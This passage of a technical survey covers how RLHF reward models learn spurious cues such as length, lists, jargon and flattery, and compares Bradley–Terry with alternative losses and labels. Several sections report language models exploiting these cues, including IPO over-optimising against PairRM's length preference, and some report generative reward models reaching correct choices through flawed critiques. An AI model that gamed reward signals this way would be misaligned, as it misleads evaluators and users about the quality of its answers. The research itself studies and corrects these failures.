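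The Bradley–Terry assumption can make narrow data easier to use, because margins add up across comparisons. Huang and colleagues studied the problem without this assumption, when the goal is a language model whose responses no alternative can reliably beat. They proved that data covering only the best language model are not enough, because knowing that a response is hard to beat also requires data on its rivals. A method that drops the assumption may therefore need broader comparisons.

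## Inspections of what reward models have learned to reward

A preference label records which response was preferred but not why. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of the labels correctly by rewarding length. This is a form of misgeneralisation rather than overfitting in the narrow sense, because the model will be about as accurate on new comparisons from the same source and will err only when the shorter response is better.

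### Cues that predict the label

Suppose the longer response wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in a dataset, and a reward model has no other way to tell the two responses apart. Adding log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, to the longer response's reward lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 on both training and held-out pairs. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.405 more precise. On a test where the shorter response is always better, the same model has an average loss of 0.916 and ranks every pair wrongly.

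Selecting responses by score also turns a mild tendency in the labels into a strict rule. The model correctly predicts that the longer response is preferred 60 per cent of the time, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring response will keep the longer one every time.

Real datasets contain tendencies of about this size. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier figures showing that the longer response won 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open preference datasets. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the public dataset that Hong and colleagues also used. Responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5 per cent of the time, and responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4 per cent of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*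 (2026) tracks other possible cues, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier theoretical work proved DPO can rely on cues such as length even with unlimited data. The cue may differ on average between preferred and rejected responses, or it may correlate with a quality people care about. But correlation alone does not make a reward model rely on length. If the model measured quality exactly and people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit would ignore length, because length would add nothing once quality was known. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length still helps them predict choices between responses they can't otherwise rank.

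Length can also be a fair cue, since longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare answers it had written under different instructions. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times lost to a single copy, which suggests that GPT-4 favoured the extra information rather than length itself. The result may not carry over to trained reward models, since GPT-4 was acting as a judge, but it suggests that a reward model could also be wrong to give longer answers no credit at all.

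### Tests that change one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate individual features from the quality that usually comes with them by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork and three commercial language models acting as judges. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

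Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the models preferred the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 per cent. People liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

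Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for length bias using mathematics questions, for which correctness is easy to check. For each question they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

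Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and none passed. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this curation can overcorrect.

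A correlation between reward and length would not have revealed this. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, the rank correlation was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. A positive correlation may simply mean that the longer answers in the benchmark are better.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias without retraining. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise correct answers from that of the verbose ones to get a direction that represents verbosity, then deleted the component of every hidden state along that direction. The DeBERTa model's correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067, and the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

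The same approach failed for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the five reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

A bias towards a cue does little damage when the compared responses hardly differ in that cue. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) analysed five reward models on short ethical scenarios. All five favoured the longer option, and each extra token raised its odds of being preferred by 7 to 15 per cent. But the options averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words, and adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

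### Scores on RM-Bench

RM-Bench, on which Hong and colleagues tested their sum-to-zero penalty, measures reliance on length and formatting together. It contains each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It pairs every style of the better response with every style of the worse one. A reward model that always scored the more elaborate style higher would get 100 per cent on the easy pairs, where the better response has the more elaborate style, and zero on the hard pairs, where the worse response does.

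| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion, trained by Xie and colleagues | 84.6% | 59.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, trained on Skywork by Wang, Donoway and Murfet | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The last two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose developers selected 26 million comparisons from 40 million. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still described this series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. Its smallest model beat a Gemma model 15 times its size on the hard pairs, so the data seem to matter more than size, although the two models also started from different language models. Even the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 22 percentage points lower on the hard pairs than on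 the easy ones.

### Pairs that are far apart count for more

Training may also favour obvious differences between responses over subtle ones, because the update to the output weights grows with both the prediction error, σ(−margin), and the distance between the two responses' hidden states, ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derived an upper limit on the update that depends on the same two factors, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters.

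Suppose a reward model ranks two pairs wrongly, each with a margin of −1, so the prediction error is 0.73 for both. If the hidden states are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the updates have lengths of 7.3 and 0.37. A third pair, also 10 apart but already ranked correctly with a margin of 2, produces an update of length 1.2, which is larger than the update from the wrongly ranked pair whose hidden states are close together.

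Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the updates grew with distance. In RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates of any category. Safety pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies, were much further apart. Distant pairs can also differ in style, so giving them more weight may lead the reward model to rely on superficial differences.

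NormBT, Xie and colleagues' correction for distance, reduces this imbalance. With a running average distance of 5, the updates for the two wrongly ranked pairs in the example both become 3.7, and the update for the correctly ranked pair falls to 0.6.

NormBT also raised RewardBench accuracy in three other combinations of language model and dataset, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points overall and by 3.3 to 7.6 points in reasoning. Most of the rankings it corrected involved pairs with similar hidden states, as the analysis predicts. On RM-Bench, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy rose from 29.5 to 32.5 per cent on hard pairs and fell by 0.8 points on easy pairs. The model still ranked the wrong answer higher in two thirds of the hard pairs, so unequal updates can explain only a small part of its reliance on style.

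### Reweighting the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet, of the research organisation Resolution, looked for the training pairs responsible for the bias. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model on 74,508 Skywork comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained it further with added noise to sample many slightly different versions of the network, and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the three kinds of RM-Bench pairs.

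If the versions that do better on a particular training pair tend to do worse on RM-Bench's hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should make the hard pairs worse. The estimated effect of a pair on a benchmark loss is

−Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled versions. A positive value means that more weight on the pair should raise the benchmark loss.

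The researchers next aimed to raise the loss on easy pairs, where style helps, and lower it on normal and hard pairs. Treating the effects as linear, they calculated the smallest overall change in the data weights that would shift the losses this way. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the roughly 5 per cent of pairs that received a negative weight, then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. They call the whole procedure patterning.

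A more detailed version set separate targets for the three kinds of pairs in each of five subject areas. These are averages over five training runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Skywork | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

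With three targets, the gain of 14.2 points on hard pairs came with an almost equal loss on easy pairs. The new model relied less on style but judged substance no better, since its accuracy fell slightly when the styles matched. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent on chat, but only from 29.1 to 29.4 per cent on code. The original model was right about code just 52 per cent of the time even when the styles matched, so it may have judged code almost entirely by style.

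On safe requests that a model should answer, reweighting cut accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the better response was a full answer in a richer style than the worse one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, even though length was a good guide to the better response in them. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on hard pairs remained.

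The weights did more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and reweighting by length alone did much worse. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

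These gains are less impressive than they would be on an independent benchmark, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many separate features. It compared 500 answers with and without Markdown, found the features that responded most consistently to the formatting, and switched off ten of them. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers of the reward models. Without any retraining, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, and by 10.3 in the best case.

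### When removing one cue strengthens another

Cues are often correlated, so a language model prevented from exploiting one may exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately, neither of which happened without the penalty.

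Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far. The difference may appear only in responses that the language model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. The same problem applies to patterning and SteerRM, whose main results are accuracies on fixed benchmarks.

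### Whether another loss would learn the same cues

Almost any loss trained on the same labels would reward length in the opening example. Let f(m) be a loss that depends only on the margin m and is falling at m = 0. If the longer response wins 60 per cent of the time and receives an extra reward m, the average loss is

0.6 f(m) + 0.4 f(−m)

At m = 0 the slope of this average is 0.2 f′(0), which is negative, so a small reward for length always lowers the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss, IPO's squared loss and the hinge loss all meet the condition. With IPO's loss, the margin would settle at 0.1 instead of 0.405, and the reward model would still rank the longer response first every time.

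The choice of loss affects how large the reward for a cue can become. If the longer response won every comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss would push the margin up without limit, while the IPO loss would stop raising it at 0.5. But the observed rates are only 56 to 63 per cent.

Xie and colleagues' distance factor also appears with losses other than Bradley–Terry. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of any loss f(m) on the margin m with respect to the output weights is f′(m) · (h⁺ − h⁻), so distant pairs get larger updates. The choice of f changes only the factor f′(m).

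Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for commercial judges support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the answers directly, without a Bradley–Terry reward layer, and still favoured wordy and vague answers more than people did. They preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The comparison doesn't fully exclude the influence of Bradley–Terry rewards, because the models' developers may have used them in earlier training.

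Experiments that keep the loss and change the data are more informative. Patterning raised accuracy on hard pairs by 14 points with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a cue such as length, with a random choice of winner. Averaged over both possible labels, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin on such a pair is

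½ tanh(m / 2)

A tied pair gives no training signal when the model scores the two responses equally, and the signal grows with the margin between the scores, so training pushes the margin back towards zero. Ties on which the model already has a large margin therefore tend to be the most useful, and Moya and colleagues found that selecting them reduced reliance on cues with fewer added pairs than random selection. These results suggest that a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can unlearn a cue when the comparisons separate that cue from quality.

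### What a binary label leaves out

Ties supply part of the missing reason for a preference by showing what should not affect it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's written explanations to supply the reason directly. It studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning and reward them only for the correct choice, so a model can earn the reward half the time by guessing between the two, whatever its critique says.

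The researchers compared critiques by several models with human critiques of the same responses. Typically, 20 to 30 per cent of the models' correct choices came with a flawed critique, and the rate was higher for some models. This was very uncommon on mathematics problems, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer. Another language model measured the similarity between critiques, so a valid reason that the human hadn't mentioned could count as a flaw. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, the best judge model using the main points of each critique agreed with the label 45 times.

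These models don't use the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result is further evidence that the labels are part of the problem. An ordinary reward model learns from the same kind of label but produces no critique, so researchers must infer the basis for its scores from tests like those above.

Wang, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for critiques that matched the main points of the human critique, given only when the choice was also correct. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained this way chose correctly more often on held-out comparisons than the same models trained on choices alone. Because written explanations are expensive, they also trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons that had no explanation.

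The advantage over other generative reward models looks small in a later comparison. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method averaged 71.8 per cent across 16 benchmark subsets. RM-R1, another generative reward model built on a Qwen model of the same size, averaged 71.2 per cent.

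## Comparisons with methods that change or drop the model

If the Bradley–Terry model were the main cause of these failures, replacing it and keeping everything else the same should reduce them. Few published comparisons come close to doing this. Researchers who replace the model usually also change the labels, the responses or the form of the loss, and any of these changes could explain an improvement.

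### A game without rewards

Wu and colleagues argue in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that a single score per response can't describe inconsistent preferences. They cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky that found such inconsistencies in people's choices, and a 2023 experiment in which a model that predicted pairwise preferences directly was more accurate than a Bradley–Terry reward model.

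Their alternative is a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and the model whose response people prefer wins. At the game's equilibrium, a language model wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. In the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, a model that always writes A loses 70 per cent of the time to one that always writes C. A model that writes all three equally often wins exactly half the time against any opponent.

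Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) approaches the equilibrium in rounds. Let πₜ be the language model in round t, and let P(y ≻ πₜ | x) be the probability that people prefer response y to a random response from πₜ. The exact update is

πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x)) / Z(x)

where η sets the size of the step and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. RLHF tilts the reference model's probabilities in the same way, but towards a fixed reward. Here the win rate against the current model replaces the reward, and the current model replaces the reference model. Taking logarithms gives

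log(πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Z(x)

DPO gets rid of log Z(x) by subtracting one response's equation from the other's. SPPO keeps the two responses separate, replaces log Z(x) with the constant η/2, and minimises the squared error

(log(π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½))²

A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should therefore become more likely, and one that wins fewer should become less likely.

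Wu and colleagues proved convergence at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, assuming exact updates and an η that shrinks at the same rate. Their experiments ran for three rounds with η fixed at 1,000 and kept the last model instead of the average. At that setting, the constant η/2 is also a rough substitute for log Z(x). If people ranked the responses consistently, so that win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, log Z(x) would be about 993 instead of 500. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the method in practice.

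The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, split evenly across three rounds. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, then compared them by reading two responses together and estimating the probability that the first was better. Its estimates need not fit a single ranking. For each prompt, SPPO trained the model on the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, using each one's estimated win rate against all five.

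### Comparison with iterative DPO and IPO

The researchers also ran iterative versions of DPO and IPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model. All three methods trained on fresh responses, so differences between them come from the loss and the form of the labels. These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
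|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

The starting model scored 17.1 per cent. In the first round, DPO gained 6.7 points and SPPO 7.7, so most of the early improvement came from the fresh responses and PairRM judgements that the methods share. The methods diverged only in later rounds, when SPPO kept improving and the other two declined.

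Another DPO run came closer to SPPO. The company Snorkel had published a model trained from the same starting model with three rounds of DPO, also with PairRM as the judge. It scored 26.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, 2.1 points below SPPO. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain that gap. The Snorkel model scored 7.58 on MT-Bench against SPPO's 7.59, and 20.7 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, against SPPO's 23.3.

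IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry loss, yet it finished below DPO. PairRM's judgements favoured the final IPO model over the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 Turbo's strongly favoured the SPPO model. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. If so, this is over-optimisation against a preference model that doesn't make the Bradley–Terry assumption.

SPPO's gains probably don't come from better handling of cycles. The method averages each response's win rates, which again gives each response a single number, although that number can change from round to round. When the researchers estimated the win rates from only the two responses used in training, which can't form a cycle, the final score was 28.3 per cent, almost the same as before.

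The paper's own explanation for SPPO's advantage over IPO has more to do with likelihood displacement. For a pair with a single label, SPPO sets a target implicit reward of ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one, whereas IPO sets a target only for the difference. The separate targets discourage updates that make both responses less likely. However, SPPO also uses estimated win rates where the other methods use only better-or-worse labels, so the experiment can't show how much the separate targets contributed.

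### Vectors instead of single rewards

A more direct test is to give the reward model itself the ability to represent cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do this with the General Preference Model, which assigns each response a vector. In two dimensions, response i has the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ), and its score against response j is

s(i ≻ j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

The predicted probability of preferring i is σ(s). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score s, so the two probabilities add up to one. If b is 1 for every response, the score is aᵢ − aⱼ, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

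If A, B and C are spaced equally around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), the scores of A against B, B against C and C against A are all 0.866. The model therefore predicts a 70 per cent preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of single rewards can produce this cycle. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, such vectors can reproduce any set of pairwise scores. The model also needs less computation than PairRM because it processes each response only once. One hundred responses require 100 passes, whereas a model that processes them in pairs has 4,950 pairs to compare.

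To test the model on cycles, the researchers used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses in which, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They built four datasets of 216 to 363 examples and trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on them for 50 passes. On different pairs from the same datasets, the General Preference Model was right every time, and the Bradley–Terry model was right between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent of the time. Any fixed ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry model wasn't far below the maximum it could score. The cycles exist because the researchers changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so the test confirms that vectors can represent cycles but doesn't measure how often cycles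 occur when people judge responses as a whole.

The difference was smaller on ordinary data. With training on about 80,000 Skywork comparisons, using vectors instead of a single-number reward raised the RewardBench average from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The vector figures are for the best of four vector sizes. RewardBench compares one better response with one worse response, so a correct single-number reward would score 100 per cent. The vectors may instead have helped the model to learn from its training data.

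Unlike the Bradley–Terry baseline, the General Preference Model also scales every vector to the same length and uses the prompt to weight each pair of dimensions. Averaged over the four vector sizes, the full 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.7 per cent. It scored 90.5 without the scaling, no better than the Bradley–Terry model, and 91.1 without both the scaling and the prompt weights. So at this size the gain depends on details unrelated to cycles. With the smaller Gemma model, every version beat the Bradley–Terry baseline by more than five points.

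Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either with SPPO or with their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces the win rate with the average score s. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates after three rounds:

| Training method and size of preference model | Bradley–Terry, length-corrected | Vectors, length-corrected | Bradley–Terry, uncorrected | Vectors, uncorrected |
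|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |

In all four cases, the vector model led to higher uncorrected win rates but lower length-corrected ones. The language models trained with it wrote longer answers, which the researchers suggest may be more comprehensive. They also tried correcting for length in the training itself. After one round of this training with the 2-billion-parameter models, the more expressive vector model brought no benefit by length-corrected win rate, which was 45.6 per cent with vectors and 45.5 per cent with Bradley–Terry rewards, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

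The table is also relevant to the argument for SPPO, because the method evidently works well without a preference model that allows cycles. SPPO reached 40.0 per cent with a 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, slightly above the 38.8 per cent that Wu and colleagues reported for the same Llama model with PairRM, although the two preference models differ in size and training data.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

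Another way to avoid the Bradley–Terry loss is to ask annotators for ratings and train a regression model to predict them. Earlier comparisons of the two approaches used different datasets for each. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

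Most pairs had at least three usable judgements. The researchers averaged the three most similar and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The strength of preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 per cent of the time.

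The regression model predicted each response's helpfulness rating and minimised the squared error. For the Bradley–Terry models, the researchers tried three losses, where m is the reward margin and k is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

ordinary: −log σ(m)

with a required margin: −log σ(m − k)

scaled: −k log σ(m)

The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the data. If the model gives a margin of 1 to a pair with a strength of 3, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94, and the loss with a required margin is 2.13, which is high even though the model has ranked the pair correctly.

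All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench, and the Bradley–Terry models scored as follows:

| Starting point | Ordinary | Required margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| The trained regression model | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

Regression beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by 1.5 points, but it beat the scaled loss, which is also a Bradley–Terry loss, by only 0.3. Most of its advantage over the ordinary loss therefore came from using the strength of preferences, which that loss ignores. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the choice between the two approaches matters less than using everything the annotators recorded.

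Combining the two gave the best result. Training on ratings first and then on preferences with the scaled loss scored 93.7 per cent, and extrapolating the change in the network's weights between those two stages raised this to 94.1. When the researchers derived the preferences from the ratings instead of using the new labels, the second stage scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. The gain therefore came from the new labels, not merely from a second round of training.

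Small differences in these scores mean little, because for each setting the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The discarded preference pairs also apparently stayed in the ratings data, so the datasets don't match perfectly.

The experiment supports one theoretical objection to the Bradley–Terry loss. Training the Bradley–Terry model for more than one pass led to overfitting, with a much higher validation loss and lower RewardBench scores, whereas the regression model trained for two passes. A preference label sets no finite target for the margin between two rewards, while a rating sets a target between 0 and 4 for the reward itself. The best Bradley–Terry model's rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, but its ranking was still excellent, so stopping after one pass was enough to avoid serious damage.

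Wang and colleagues also trained models that, like PairRM, took both responses as input and picked the better one, which allows them to represent cyclic preferences. This approach scored 90.0 per cent, below the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and 88.1 per cent when the model was also trained to write the annotators' reasons. These results conflict with the 2023 result that Wu and colleagues cited. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two responses at once is harder than scoring one, and they caution that their dataset was small.

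Changing the loss made even less difference in chat models trained with DPO. The ordinary, required-margin and scaled versions had length-corrected win rates of 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Methods that trained on fresh responses did better. PPO reached 43.8 per cent, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 57.6. Both used the reward model that scored 94.1, so they benefited from the ratings as well as from fresh responses. But the final stage of that reward model's training used a Bradley–Terry loss.

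### Correct order and plain classifiers

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that a reward model often needs only to rank responses correctly. If so, other losses could work just as well. They support this with a theorem that links agreement with annotators to agreement with the true order, assuming that annotators are more often right when the true rewards are further apart. A model that agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are too unreliable. This requires very clean data. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model must match 99.75 per cent of the labels to guarantee that it orders 75 per cent minus κ of pairs correctly. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other far less often than the model would need to match the labels, so the theorem guarantees nothing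 useful for such data. It also doesn't help with PPO, where the size of the margins matters.

Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as the alternative. They split each comparison into two examples, a preferred response labelled 1 and a rejected response labelled 0. The classifier learns to predict the label from a prompt and a single response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. For a neural network trained with the usual classification loss, this loss has only the two terms that Yuan and colleagues added to the Bradley–Terry loss.

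Suppose that people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and that these are the only two responses. The classifier learns a reward of 1.386 for A and −1.386 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their difference of 2.772 implies a preference of 94 per cent, so the order is right but the probability is too high. The classifier can still produce infinite estimates because, with one label per pair, its loss keeps falling as the two rewards move apart, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

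The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs. Six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Gold reward models supplied the labels, to which the researchers added random errors. They trained small networks on fixed embeddings of the text, using either the Bradley–Terry loss or the classification loss, and also tried a classifier made of decision trees. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses and measured the improvement in gold reward.

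The classifiers did better overall, and they kept their advantage as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than theirs as the error rate rose towards 38 per cent. Error rates in real annotation may well be high enough to favour classifiers. If annotators err independently and equally often on every pair, the 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies that each one errs about 16 per cent of the time.

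Misspecification can't explain the classifiers' advantage, because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in gold reward and β sets their reliability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with all the rewards multiplied by β, yet the Bradley–Terry model usually did worse than the classifiers. The more likely cause is how the two loss functions behave with limited, noisy data. The embeddings were fixed, so the result may not hold for reward models that train the whole network.

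Changing which responses were compared also helped, whichever loss the researchers used. They let the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, so the annotators make fewer labelling errors. If the rewards for one prompt are normally distributed and β is 1, annotators label 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly when the variance is 1 and 84.3 per cent when it is 10. Reward models trained on these cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Cross-prompt comparisons helped little when the alternative was to pair the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. A gold model can easily compare answers to unrelated questions, but the experiment didn't test whether people can do so reliably.

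### Ties and degrees of preference

Methods that use richer labels still assign one reward to each response, as Bradley–Terry does, but they record more than which response won. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that developers often collect such labels and then discard them. The Llama 3 team asked annotators to choose among four degrees of preference, but merged the two strongest and dropped the two weakest for training.

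Their loss replaces the usual label with a number z between 0 and 1:

−z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log σ(−m)

A tie has a target z of 0.5 and a best margin of zero. "Slightly better" has a z of 0.75 and a best margin of log 3, or 1.10. A plain "better" still has a z of 1, so its best margin is infinite. Label smoothing has the same form but gives every pair the same target, whereas here the target depends on the annotator's answer.

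The method assumes that the labels average out to the true preference. To encourage this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would choose that response. If the assumption holds, finer labels reduce noise when data are limited and do not change the best fit with unlimited data. For a pair on which people split 80 to 20, an ordinary label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, scored as 0.5, and they choose the better response 60 per cent of the time and a tie 40 per cent, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06.

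In one set of experiments, reward models trained on three or five levels of preference were more accurate than those trained on two, both on familiar data and data from other sources. Replacing some ordinary comparisons with ties, while keeping the total number the same, also helped up to a point. Since the formula for the reward stays the same, these gains come from the extra information in the labels.

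Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, change the formula as well. They use a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + θ · exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability that y₂ wins has the same form with the responses swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The constant θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

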